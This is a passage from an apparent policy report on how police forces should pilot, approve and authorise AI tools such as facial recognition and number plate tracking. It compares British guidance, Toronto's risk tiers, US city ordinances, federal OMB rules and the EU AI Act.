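| Money for operators and for following up leads | Planning | Operators hurry, or leads go unchecked |
| The right to audit the software and disclose its error rates in court | Before the contract | The supplier may refuse access or charge for it |
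| Notice of new versions, and the right to delay them | Before the contract | The force may run software that it has not tested |
| A log of each search, with the image, settings, full list of candidates, operator and reason | Design or purchase specification | Nobody can recreate the missing records |
| A command that stops searches and blocks access | Design or purchase specification | The force has to wait for the supplier or disconnect the whole system |
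| A test on the force's own images, with results for each demographic group | Before the first real search | Innocent people may already have become suspects |
| An assessment of the effects on rights and data protection | A draft in planning, the final version before the first real search | The assessment can no longer prevent harm from earlier searches |
| Training for operators | Before the first real search | Untrained staff may already have passed on wrong matches |
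| Spot checks by supervisors | The first months of use | Little, if the log is complete |

The log should take priority because other controls depend on it. A force with a complete log can start spot checks in its second year and still examine searches from the first. Without one, the force may be unable to reproduce an old search, and it would have to rely on someone's memory to learn why an operator chose one face over another.

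A missing audit right is easier to fix, since the parties can renegotiate the contract or wait for it to end. A force can safely adjust some controls as it learns, including the number of searches that supervisors sample, the wording of guidance and the length of refresher courses. Trying to perfect these before anyone has used the tool is probably a waste of the project team's time.

### Controls first or a pilot first

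The table supports the claim that controls must come first, but there is a serious case for starting with a small supervised pilot. Laboratory tests measure the software but reveal much less about how tired officers use it on poor images. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025) warns that bias can enter during the rollout even when earlier tests found none. It also recommends interviewing and observing users to see whether the human in the loop exercises judgement or just accepts the output, and evaluators need actual users for this. A force that builds every control before a pilot may also spend a lot on a tool that turns out to be useless, and then feel obliged to keep it.

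But the people whose faces officers search during a pilot have the same rights as anyone else, including under the equality duty. Pilots are also too common to treat as an exception. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* describes research that identified 70 police AI tools, of which 27 were live and around 34 were at the pilot or trial stage. Excusing pilots from the controls would excuse nearly half of these tools. The same research found that AI was already delivering real value in tasks such as transcription and redaction, but only where forces had designed it carefully and evaluated it well. This finding supports careful planning, but it does not show that every control must be in place before any use, since a full evaluation requires some use.

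Small pilots are also bad at detecting rare harm. Suppose one search in 500 leads to a wrongful arrest. A pilot of 200 searches would have about a two-in-three chance of producing no wrongful arrests, and the force could easily conclude that the tool was safe. At 10,000 searches a year, the same tool would lead to about 20 wrongful arrests a year. A pilot can show whether operators understand the screen or whether searches save time, but a few weeks without a wrongful arrest is weak evidence that the tool won't cause one later.

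The better rule is to require, before the pilot starts, any control that protects people during it or preserves evidence about it. These controls include limits on use, trained operators, a log and a way to stop the tool. The pilot can then help settle how many staff a full service needs, how the screen should look and how many candidates it should show. If the pilot contract leads automatically to a full one, it must also include the audit right, because the force will have no later chance to bargain.

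### Before a pilot touches real cases

A police force can learn a lot about how well a tool works without affecting a live investigation. It can first run the tool on closed cases in which it already knows who the person was, and count how often the tool identifies them. It can then run the tool alongside current investigations without showing investigators the results. Before this second step, it needs to decide what to do if the tool appears to identify a dangerous suspect, because staff will find it hard to ignore such a result. Both steps use personal data, so they need a legal basis and a data protection assessment.

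Testing by others reduces this work but does not replace it. Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing* reports that PoliceAI, a new national centre, is to run sandbox tests (trials in a controlled setting) and compare commercial products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that each EU member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2027. Local tests are still necessary because cameras, images and populations differ. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025) requires forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had. These initial tests must establish that the tool is safe, is lawful and works as intended.

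The College of Policing's *Getting started* (2025) tells forces to complete vetting and data access agreements for outside parties before testing begins. Under the College's *Governance* (2025), forces should not put any AI into use without ethical scrutiny, and they must tell the office of the elected police and crime commissioner in advance.

The pilot then needs a fair comparison. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises public bodies to document their existing processes precisely before they introduce the AI. The College considers a randomised trial the most robust method. In a face search pilot, the force could randomly assign half of the suitable cases to the new tool and half to the usual methods. It would count correct identifications, wrong leads and hours of work in both groups, including the hours investigators spend ruling out innocent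 people. If randomisation is impractical, the College suggests comparing how results change over time in a group of cases that uses the tool and a group that does not. For a higher-risk tool with little earlier testing, it recommends an outside evaluator such as a university.

Before the first real case, the project team should write down at least these rules:

- which offences, databases and operators the pilot covers, and the maximum number of searches
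- that nobody may arrest a person on the strength of a match alone
- that the log must work, and that the force will keep its records for defendants and evaluators
- who can halt the pilot, and which results require them to do so
- the date on which it ends

The pilot's stopping rule needs to specify events or thresholds, such as one wrongful arrest or a false match rate above a set level. If the team waits until something goes wrong to set the rule, the people who most want the project to succeed may decide whether the failure counts. On the pilot's final date, the software should block further searches until a manager has read the results and signed a new decision. Otherwise, the pilot can become permanent because nobody switches it off.

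## Who approves the adoption of a tool

An end date for a pilot only works as a control if someone with the authority to refuse adoption then reviews the results. In England and Wales, the chief constable decides whether to adopt a tool. In Toronto, a civilian board decides on the riskier tools. In some American cities the elected council votes, and US federal agencies mostly approve their own tools. Who approves a tool matters because a chief under pressure to cut crime may weigh its risks differently from a councillor whose constituents will be monitored with it.

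Number plate tracking shows the differences. A supplier might offer a police force a service that stores readings from hundreds of roadside cameras and uses AI to work out each vehicle's usual routes. It could help officers find a kidnapper's car within minutes, but it would also record the movements of thousands of drivers who are not suspects.

### The approval chain in British forces

The College of Policing's *Appendix 2* (2025) suggests a role for each person involved in such a purchase. Combined with the College of Policing's advice on governance, it produces roughly this chain:

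1. The project lead works out what the force needs, deals with the supplier, collects specialist advice and designs the governance arrangements.
2. The data protection officer conducts the data protection impact assessment. The delivery team assesses the effect on equality, and lawyers look for legal problems.
3. An information security officer assesses the security risks, and the head of information security must authorise deployment.
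4. An ethics committee or similar forum examines the proposal and gives advice.
5. The force tells the office of the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees it, that it proposes to adopt the tool, and makes sure the office knows before any deployment.
6. The chief constable authorises both the purchase and the use of the tool.

The head of information security is the only person in this chain, apart from the chief constable, whose authorisation the College expressly requires. Nobody responsible for privacy or discrimination has the same power to stop a plate tracking service, which could be secure and still far too intrusive.

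Two of the roles also lack independence. The project lead designs the governance arrangements for a project they are trying to deliver. The data protection officer conducts an assessment that someone else should check. The Data Protection Act 2018 divides the work better, because it makes the force responsible for the assessment and requires the officer to advise on it.

There is still a good reason to leave the final decision with the chief constable. The College holds the chief accountable for the tool. It expects them to be satisfied that the tool is effective and safe and that officers have clear guidance. If an outside committee decided, the chief could blame the committee when something went wrong.

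The commissioner's office has no veto either, but the commissioner sets the force's budget, so early notice gives the office some influence. For the plate tracking service, the commissioner could ask how long the supplier will keep the readings, or decline to fund the contract. The College asks forces to tell the office about any proposed adoption, so the commissioner should be able to raise such questions before the force signs a contract.

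### Ethics committees and the limits of advice

The College strongly encourages forces to use an independent ethics committee when a risk assessment indicates a high risk to people's rights. The commissioner's office should run the committee, and its chair should be independent. Members should include people with policing backgrounds and academics in fields such as law and computer science. The membership should represent the area's communities as far as possible. A lower-risk tool still needs an ethical forum separate from the project board. For high-risk tools of national significance, forces can consult the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office.

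This scrutiny is advisory, so a chief constable can adopt the plate tracking service even if the whole committee objects. The force should record the committee's advice and how it affected the decision, and publish that record where appropriate. This may discourage careless decisions, but it probably won't deter a chief who is determined to adopt the service.

Winch (2026), in *Who governs the algorithm?*, presents the West Midlands ethics panel as a model for other forces. The panel advises the commissioner and the chief constable on projects that the force's data analysts propose. Winch, a former West Midlands superintendent, describes such panels as critical friends. He wants legal structures, regulation and inspection in addition to the panels' advice.

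An ethics committee's advice may not be followed, as a case in Bristol shows. In *Police use of AI*, written for the campaign group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) says that the city council and Avon and Somerset Police put data on more than 90 per cent of Bristol's population, including records of mental health and free school meals, into a predictive database. They used the data to build models that gave adults and children risk scores. After years of use, they quietly shut down two of the models because the scores were inaccurate. A police ethics committee had warned in 2016 that the public must know how and why the police were making such predictions, but nobody told the people of Bristol.

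The force also had its own ethics group for reviewing AI. A records request in 2023 showed that the group had never met, because the force had not identified a potential ethical issue in any of its models. The people who built the models could therefore avoid scrutiny by not identifying any issues. The College's later guidance partly fixes this by requiring some ethical scrutiny of every tool. But the force still decides, through its own risk assessment, whether a tool goes to a fully independent committee, so a tool can miss that review if the force underestimates its risk.

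In November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in May 2028. Whoever takes over their work will have to decide whether to keep running the committees.

INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Roadmap* (2024) recommends an oversight committee inside the police force. It would be the chief's lead adviser on ethics and human rights, carry out impact assessments and follow each system from planning to monitoring. Its members should have expertise in areas such as law, ethics and public engagement. Unlike an outside panel that meets a few times a year, an internal committee can see confidential plans early and question a project lead every week.

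INTERPOL and UNICRI say that this committee should be independent, but they don't explain how it can be independent of the chief who appoints it and controls its members' careers. They allow small forces to give the role to one or a few people, but warn that this could create a bottleneck and that no single person has all the necessary expertise. A small force might do better to share a committee with neighbouring forces.

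### A police board that approves by risk

The Toronto Police Services Board, the civilian body that governs the city's police, can veto the adoption of AI tools. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022), which it amended in January 2024, divides new AI tools into five tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What the police must do |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Tools without a qualified human in the loop, mass surveillance, predictions of who will offend, data from illegal or unknown sources | Not adopt the tool |
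| High | Facial recognition, tools that help identify people for arrest or questioning, tools that suggest where to send officers | Obtain the Board's approval, then monitor the tool for 24 months after full deployment |
| Moderate | Tools whose mistakes a human checker may struggle to notice, tools trained on the force's own data | Obtain the Board's approval, then monitor the tool for 12 months after full deployment |
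| Low | Other tools that help staff make administrative decisions about the public | Inform the Board and explain the rating |
| Minimal | Everything else | Follow the force's internal procedures |

In Toronto, the police would have to assess the risk of the plate tracking service before they applied for a grant to pay for it. The tool would count as at least high risk, because it helps officers find people to arrest or question. The chief would then report to the Board on the need for the tool, its legal basis, its accuracy, the vendor's record, the results of public consultation and the plan for reducing harm. The Board could order an independent review, ask for more analysis, allow a pilot within set limits or approve the purchase. It would consider the report in public, apart from any confidential material.

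But the service might belong in the extreme tier, whose tools the police are not allowed to adopt. The Board's definition of mass surveillance includes analysing indiscriminately collected data on a significant part of a population, and cameras that record every passing car arguably do that. Live facial recognition raises the same problem. A witness who presented the policy to Canadian MPs said that any tool using facial recognition counts as high risk, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. But cameras with live facial recognition scan everyone who passes, so a strict reader could put them in the extreme tier.

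The rating is therefore as important as the vote, and the police make the first rating. PIAC, a Canadian public interest group, criticised the draft policy because its criteria were imprecise and rated some tools too low. The final policy lets the public raise concerns through the Board's website, and the Board's executive director must report a likely misrating to the Board. But people can raise concerns only about tools they know about. The police must publish a list of their high, moderate and low risk tools, but not the minimal risk ones, so a tool that they wrongly rate as minimal could stay hidden.

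The policy deals well with tools whose purpose changes. If the police bought plate readers to find stolen cars and later wanted to map drivers' routes, the new use could count as a new technology and need its own assessment. The police must also report to the Board within 15 months of fully deploying a moderate or high risk tool, and again within 27 months if the tool is high risk. The Board then decides whether they may keep using it. A veto may be harder to use by then, but the Board will have results from actual use to consider.

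Other boards in Ontario have adopted similar policies. The York Regional Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* (2026) provides for the board to review tools that have a moderate to high risk of disproportionately affecting some members of the community. Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework* reports that the province has no framework of its own, so each board sets the rules for its force. London, Ontario, drew on the policies of York, Peel and Toronto. A supplier could still get different decisions on the same tool in neighbouring cities, even though cars and suspects move between them.

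### A vote by an elected council

Some American cities give the decision to elected politicians. Under Oakland's surveillance ordinance of 2018, the police department must describe a new surveillance technology, its costs and its effects on civil liberties, and propose a policy for its use. A citizens' privacy commission reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation to the city council, which may approve the proposal only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective.

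San Francisco passed a similar ordinance in 2019. It requires a department to submit an impact report and get a policy approved by the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council. In March 2024, however, voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy. The police can then continue unless the supervisors vote against it. A San Francisco officer could therefore start using the plate tracking service without waiting for a vote, as an Oakland officer would have to.

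A council can also decide on a whole class of tools at once. Both cities banned police use of facial recognition in 2019. Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), a digest of surveillance news, reports that the council of Bath, Maine, voted 8–1 to ban plate readers, before anyone had installed them there. Ventura, California, voted 5–2 to end its contract for 23 cameras.

Councils have a better claim than a police chief to decide how much surveillance a city should accept, because residents can vote them out. They are less well placed to judge whether a supplier's error rates are believable. A vote on purchases can also miss tools that the police don't own. A department without cameras could ask a neighbouring force or a homeowners' association for its plate readings, and an ordinance that covered only purchases would not stop it.

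### US federal agencies and their waivers

Federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to agencies such as the FBI but not to city or state police, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its risk management rules.

The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that many law enforcement tools are high-impact, including those that identify suspects, forecast crime or track private vehicles over time in public spaces. The plate tracking service would therefore be presumed high-impact, and a human check on its output would not automatically change that.

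Before using the service, the agency would have to test it and assess its impact. Someone in the agency who had not helped develop the service would review the assessment, and the official accepting the risk would sign it. OMB wants that official to be at the lowest appropriate level and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the mission's result. This puts the decision close to people who understand the work, but the person who signs may also be the one who most wants the tool.

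The agency must also train operators, monitor the tool and provide suitable human oversight. Only its chief AI officer can waive these requirements. To waive one, the officer must find in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year. The agency must normally publish a summary too.

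Agencies have used few waivers, but they can avoid the requirements in other ways. An official can decide in writing that a tool is not high-impact, and pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make their high-impact tools comply or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy had exempted two high-impact tools by reclassifying them.

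FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had operated a license plate reader since September 2025. In July 2026, three months after the deadline, its parent department again listed the tool as a pilot in its public inventory. The department gave no reason, and it deleted the entries about safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". The agency may have reduced the tool's use enough to make it a genuine pilot, but outsiders could not tell from the inventory.

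The deadline had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs provided the required information for 90 deployed high-impact tools, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. Law enforcement's record looks worse. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* cites an outside analysis, which found that none of the FBI's deployed high-impact tools had completed the required steps as the deadline approached.

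The Department of Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer more power. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a directive in force since September lets the officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including prohibitions such as the one on improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that a rule with a built-in way to turn it off is not a rule, and objected that the directive requires no independent review, public notice or expiry date.

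Waivers under the directive must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting duties should still apply to OMB's own requirements. The department's additional prohibitions are less protected, because the official who promotes AI in the department can now lift them.

### PoliceAI and its public register

Britain is building a national centre that will inform adoption decisions but not make them. Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) reports that the centre, hosted by the College of Policing, opened on 10 June 2026 with £75 million over three years. Its AI Lab is to develop tools and test commercial ones. Few forces could afford such tests on their own. A chief constable considering the plate tracking service, for example, could use the lab's results to see how it performed in British conditions.

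Digital Watch lists both oversight and helping forces adopt AI among the functions of the PoliceAI centre. The same organisation could therefore build a tool, encourage forces to use it and then report on whether it was safe. Even honest testers may find it awkward to criticise a colleague's product. PoliceAI also has no reported power to forbid a purchase, so a police chief could buy a tool that had done badly in the centre's tests.

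The centre is also due to publish a register of the AI that police use in operations, with details of testing, governance checks and safeguards. The government's announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, promised a first version by the autumn. By early December 2026, neither the centre nor the press appeared to have reported its publication.

The register may also have gaps. According to Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*, the government expects the register to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, so forces could leave out information to protect investigations, commercial interests or national security. Forces do not appear to be required to complete the register, although the government says it will act if a chief constable fails to do so.

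Voluntary disclosure has had discouraging results in Britain. The country has a national standard for publishing how public bodies use algorithms, but police forces do not have to follow it. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that only two police records had appeared under it by 2025. A compulsory register with narrow exemptions would let commissioners, journalists and neighbouring forces learn that a tool exists, which they must know before they can object to it.

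### Whether outsiders should have a veto

In June 2026 Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, argued that police should not have to wait for legislation every time they want to use a new technology. In Liberty's reply, Cardoso quotes him as saying that criminals "don't have to play by any rules" and have no governance or procurement rules to slow them down.

If a tool would help identify 50 violent offenders a year, waiting a year for permission to use it leaves some of them free to attack again. A new statute can take much longer than a year to pass, and by then suppliers may have replaced the technology it describes. People outside the police who refuse a tool seldom have to explain their decision to the victim of a crime it might have helped solve.

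Cardoso agrees that a new law for each tool would be impractical. Liberty wants one statute that can adapt to new technology, procurement rules that require tools to respect people's rights, and a regulator with the power to hold police to account. It also wants the government to fund new tools only if the force shows that they are effective, safe and lawful. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether someone outside the police should be able to reject a tool than about how quickly Parliament can legislate.

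Liberty's evidence for outside control is uneven. The Bristol database supports its case well, because officials ignored the advice they received and the public had no chance to object. Liberty's other two examples involve officers misusing chatbots in West Midlands and Derbyshire. A regulator that approved tools before adoption might not have prevented either case of misuse, since an approved chatbot can still invent facts or follow a biased instruction.

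The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, has drafted a framework for American state laws that would address much of Rowley's objection. It would be unlawful for police to use a covered AI system without authorisation, but this could come from the state legislature, a local council, a specialist regulator or the police agency itself. For example, legislators could permit biometric tools in general and leave the regulator to decide on each product. Whoever decided would have to weigh proof that the tool works against its risks. Some risks, such as discrimination that the agency cannot adequately reduce, might rule out a tool whatever its benefits.

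The framework would also let an agency waive parts of the assessment if the regulator had already approved a very similar tool for similar use, or if the assessment would seriously obstruct critical work. The agency would have to document the waiver publicly, which Bowman says the Homeland Security directive does not require. The framework also covers data that police obtain from private systems, so a department could not avoid it by using license plate readings from a homeowners' association.

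Letting the police authorise their own tools is the weakest of the framework's four options, even with public notice and comment. An outside veto is most valuable for tools that monitor or rank large numbers of people who have no say in their use. It is hard to justify for transcription software, because an outside vote could take longer than the time the tool saves. Toronto's tiers roughly follow this division, provided someone other than the police can correct a tool's rating.

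The British government has moved some way towards Liberty's position. *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* records that the government began consulting on a new legal framework for biometrics and facial recognition in December 2025, and the Home Office has since promised an independent watchdog. The watchdog would be much more effective if it could block a tool before a force bought it. Meanwhile, forces have continued to introduce tools. About two weeks after the Home Office's announcement, Crow's Nest reported that Rowley's force had launched a six-month trial in which 100 officers can photograph suspects without consent and compare the photos with a million custody images.

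### How often anyone says no

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how often police boards, councils or ethics committees refuse or change a proposal. The votes in Bath and Ventura show that refusals happen, but a newsletter about surveillance disputes is more likely to report a heated vote than a routine approval.

The closest evidence comes from a workshop in which Jorgensen and colleagues asked 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics to judge 13 uses of AI in policing. Working in small mixed groups, they rated each use as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable. Participants were broadly open to AI, and the researchers count only three uses as rejected outright. Every group that rated individual risk prediction called it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself rather than to how police might carry it out. All three groups that rated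 live facial recognition chose medium risk, which meant police could deploy it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks.

These results suggest that giving affected communities a say does not lead to a ban on every tool. But they don't predict how a real board would vote, because the organisers recruited most participants through a police programme on racial disparities, and no participant had to manage a budget, decide on a contract or give a chief constable an answer.

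A refusal rate would be hard to interpret even if someone collected one. A board that approves every proposal may not be scrutinising them, or the police may have learned not to submit bad ones. Changes to proposals, such as a shorter retention period for plate readings or a pilot in place of a full purchase, would be more informative. British forces that follow the College's guidance should already have records of their committees' advice and how it affected each decision. If they published those records, researchers could at least count how often a chief constable ignored the advice.

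## Who authorises each deployment or search

A police force that has adopted a live facial recognition van still has to decide where, when and for how long to use it, and whom to look for. In England and Wales, a senior police officer makes that decision. EU law requires a judge or an independent authority to make it, but has looser rules for searches of stored images. Whoever authorises an operation is often the last person who can stop it before the software compares anyone's face, so it matters how much that person knows and how easily they can refuse.

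### Applying for a live deployment in Britain

The College of Policing's guidance on live facial recognition describes the documents a force needs to complete before an officer authorises a deployment in writing. Suppose an inspector wants to put a camera van outside a city railway station from noon to six on a Saturday to find people wanted for robbery. The force first needs to assess the effects on the local community, equality and data protection, and complete the surveillance camera commissioner's self-assessment. Some of these documents can cover several deployments, but the authorising officer has to check that they deal with the problems this deployment raises. A separate assessment covers the operational risks on the day.

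The inspector's application then sets out the intelligence behind the operation. She needs reasonable grounds to suspect that at least one person on the watchlist will be at the station while the camera is running, and she has to record those grounds so that an objective outsider could understand them. Reports that two of the wanted men travel through the station at weekends would probably be enough, but the station being busy would not.

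This test limits where police can send the van much more than whom they can look for. Read literally, it allows a watchlist of 5,000 people if officers expect one of them to turn up. The guidance leaves the detailed criteria for watchlists to each force's policy, so the authorising officer has to compare the list with that policy and ask why each category of people belongs on it for this operation.

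Some categories include people whom police have no grounds to arrest. According to the Home Office, police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification rules. An authorising officer might still consider these stops justified at an event with large crowds and many children, but would need different reasons from those for finding a robbery suspect.

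### The superintendent's written reasons

The authorising officer must be at least a superintendent, two ranks above the inspector who wants the van. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) describes the same ranks. Between them, the application and the written authority have to explain:

- the aim of the deployment and the legal powers that support it
- why the deployment is necessary, and not just desirable, and why it is proportionate
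- why the aim makes it strictly necessary to process people's biometric data, as the Data Protection Act 2018 requires
- why less intrusive means would not achieve the aim

The superintendent also agrees the date, time, place and duration in advance, so she can change a request as well as approve or refuse it. For example, she might accept the station and the robbery suspects, but cut the six hours to three because the intelligence concerns only the afternoon, and remove people wanted for unpaid fines. She may give her decision verbally if she cannot write it down immediately, but she must record it before the deployment starts unless the case is urgent.

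The College wants one person to oversee the force's use of the technology, another to authorise each deployment and a third to command it on the ground. This separation stops the inspector from approving her own plan. However, in the College's suggested command structure, the authorising officer is also the "silver" commander and has duties in the operation. A superintendent in that position is outside the van team but still has a stake in the deployment's success.

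### Urgent deployments

In urgent cases, a force's policy may allow an inspector to authorise live facial recognition. The College of Policing gives two examples: an imminent threat to life or of serious harm, and an intelligence or investigative opportunity that leaves little time to act and is serious enough to justify the urgency. The second is much broader and could cover a tip that a wanted rapist will be in a shopping centre within the hour.

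The inspector must record the reasons and inform a superintendent as soon as practicable. The superintendent then lets the deployment continue, changes its terms or stops it. The guidance sets no limit in hours, so a short deployment could be over before the superintendent hears about it. Forces should therefore count their urgent authorisations. If a third of a force's deployments are authorised as urgent, the force is more likely to be planning badly than facing constant emergencies.

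### Changes, cancellation and review

An authorisation covers only the purposes that the authorising officer approved. If a child goes missing near the station during a deployment, the team can't add her photograph to the watchlist on its own initiative. The authorising officer has to revise the authorisation and consider whether the new search is lawful, strictly necessary, proportionate and compatible with the original purpose. A missing child would easily justify the change, but the same step might prevent officers from adding people wanted for minor offences merely because a camera is already in place.

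When the deployment ends, the force completes a cancellation report. It also judges the results against measures it chose beforehand, including a target for false alerts, and adds the deployment to a register that it should publish. The written authority must be available for independent inspection, but the guidance does not require anyone to inspect it by a certain date. Forces must delete false alerts within 31 days, so a reviewer can see those faces only before then.

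National guidance has not made practice uniform. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, said in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that he had observed differences in practice between forces during recent live deployments. He did not say whether these included the quality of the written reasons.

### Live identification under the EU AI Act

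Article 5 of the AI Act starts from a ban. Since February 2025, police in the EU may not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
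- locating or identifying someone suspected of a listed offence, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state must also pass its own law before its police can rely on these exceptions, and that law can be stricter than the Act. O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reached the same conclusion in a recent report.

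The police must then submit a reasoned request before each use and get authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The judge or authority may approve the request only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary. The police must also have assessed the effects on fundamental rights and, except in urgent cases, registered the system in an EU database.

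Under these rules, the police in the Saturday operation could look for an armed robber, but not for someone wanted for ordinary theft. They could use the system only to confirm the identity of people they were specifically targeting, so a list of everyone wanted on a warrant would be very hard to justify. A judge who had no part in the operation would decide whether the intelligence was good enough.

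In a justified emergency, the police may start without authorisation if they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. The Act sets no deadline for the judge's decision. If the judge refuses, the police must stop using the system immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs, though deletion can't undo any stops officers have already made. Under the British guidance, a superintendent can halt an urgent deployment, but there is no equivalent rule on deleting what officers have already found.

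Police must also notify the national AI product regulator and the national data protection regulator of each use. Both regulators report to the European Commission every year, and the Commission publishes annual reports based on the combined figures. These reports should eventually show how often police use live identification. To show whether judges really scrutinise requests, the figures would also have to include refusals and the changes judges make.

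### A reported Czech decision

There is little public evidence of how these authorisations work. *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice* (Preuss, 2026), a post on a Czech legal services site, describes what it calls the first decision on biometric identification under the Act. The decision-maker asked whether the place was publicly accessible, how tightly the police had limited the area and time, whether less invasive means could achieve the purpose, and what safeguards protected people's rights.

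These are sensible questions, similar to those a British superintendent should ask. But Preuss doesn't name the court or the case, or say whether the court allowed the use. He also says the decision relied on paragraph 35 of the Act's preamble, which he describes as about the circumstances of each case, although it mainly concerns prior authorisation and the urgent route. His account is therefore weak evidence of how strictly a judge will apply Article 5. A published ruling with reasons would be much stronger evidence.

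### Searches of stored images

Article 26(10) of the AI Act covers "post-remote biometric identification", which includes retrospective facial recognition. In the European Commission's published text, police who use it in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of an offence must request authorisation beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. The EU has postponed this and other high-risk rules until December 2027, and for longer for some existing systems.

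The safeguards are weaker than those for live identification. Police can search before requesting authorisation without showing that the case is urgent. An administrative authority can give the authorisation if its decision is binding and open to review by a court, but the article does not require that authority to be independent. The article also covers any criminal offence, not just a list of serious ones. If authorisation is refused, the police must still stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

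The rule also has a large exception. Police need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". If a camera records an unknown man robbing a shop, police could probably search for his face in a database of custody photographs without authorisation, because the footage links him to the crime. They would need authorisation to search three months of station footage for the face of a named man they already suspect.

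The exception makes the rule practical, because police ordinarily use a face database to identify unknown people. But it also means that the searches that can turn an innocent stranger into a suspect need no prior authorisation. If the software wrongly links a robber's face to a custody photograph, detectives get the name of someone they had no reason to investigate. Protection then has to come mainly from the operator's check and from other evidence. The article adds a little protection by forbidding any decision with an adverse legal effect that is based solely on the system's output.

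Police must record every use in the case file, including uses that need no authorisation, and submit annual reports to regulators. They may not run untargeted searches, without any link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person. Member states can adopt stricter rules, including a narrower exception.

In Britain, the College's rule about superintendents does not apply to retrospective searches or to the phone app that officers use on the street. The Home Office says that police run more than 25,000 retrospective searches of the Police National Database each month. A person's photograph may also be in a passport or immigration database, which police cannot search themselves. They ask Home Office staff, who must be satisfied that the search:

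- is in the public interest and likely to work
- follows the failure of all other reasonable, less intrusive methods
- is proportionate, and concerns serious crime, national security or the protection of life
- will produce results that the department can lawfully share

These staff can refuse a request without disappointing their own chief constable, which is an advantage over approval inside the force. But they aren't fully independent, because the Home Office is also responsible for policing policy and promotes facial recognition.

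### Choosing the person who authorises

No study appears to have compared authorisers on the same requests, so the table below gives rough judgements about four possible authorisers, based on their position and workload.

| Authoriser | Independence | Speed | Expertise | Volume | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's supervisor | Low, because they share the team's targets | Minutes | Knows the tool and often the case | High | A search of custody photographs for an unknown suspect in one crime |
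| Senior officer outside the team | Moderate, because they serve the same chief | Hours, or minutes in an emergency | Knows local crime and police powers, but perhaps not the software | A few careful decisions a day | A short live deployment with a limited watchlist |
| Independent office | High, if the police do not control its budget or appointments | Days, or hours with staff on call | Can employ technical and legal specialists | Depends on staffing | Searches of passport photographs, or a new type of live operation |
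| Judge | Highest | Days, or hours with a judge on call | Strong on law and evidence, weaker on technology | Low | Live identification at a protest, or following one person across many cameras |

There are too many searches for a judge to approve each one. If each of the 25,000 monthly searches of the Police National Database took a judge ten minutes, they would take about 4,200 hours a month. That would require about 28 full-time judges working 150 hours a month each, before counting local databases and phone searches. Ten minutes would also be too short for a difficult case. A supervisor can authorise routine searches if the force limits which offences and databases they cover and somebody later checks a sample.

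Live deployments are much less frequent than searches, so more scrutiny of each one is practical. It is also better justified, because each deployment can scan thousands of people whom nobody suspects. There is still a reasonable case for having a superintendent authorise them, because she knows whether the robbery intelligence is recent and whether the station has enough officers to respond to alerts. A judge would depend on the police for both facts and would normally hear only their side. But when the main danger is that police will misuse their power, as with cameras at a protest against the police, a superintendent's local knowledge does not make up for her lack of independence.

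Searching passport photographs exposes far more people to false matches than searching custody photographs. Most of these people have never been suspects, and they gave their pictures to the passport office so that they could travel. An independent office would be well suited to approving these searches because there should be fewer requests than for custody searches, and its specialists could learn from handling them regularly.

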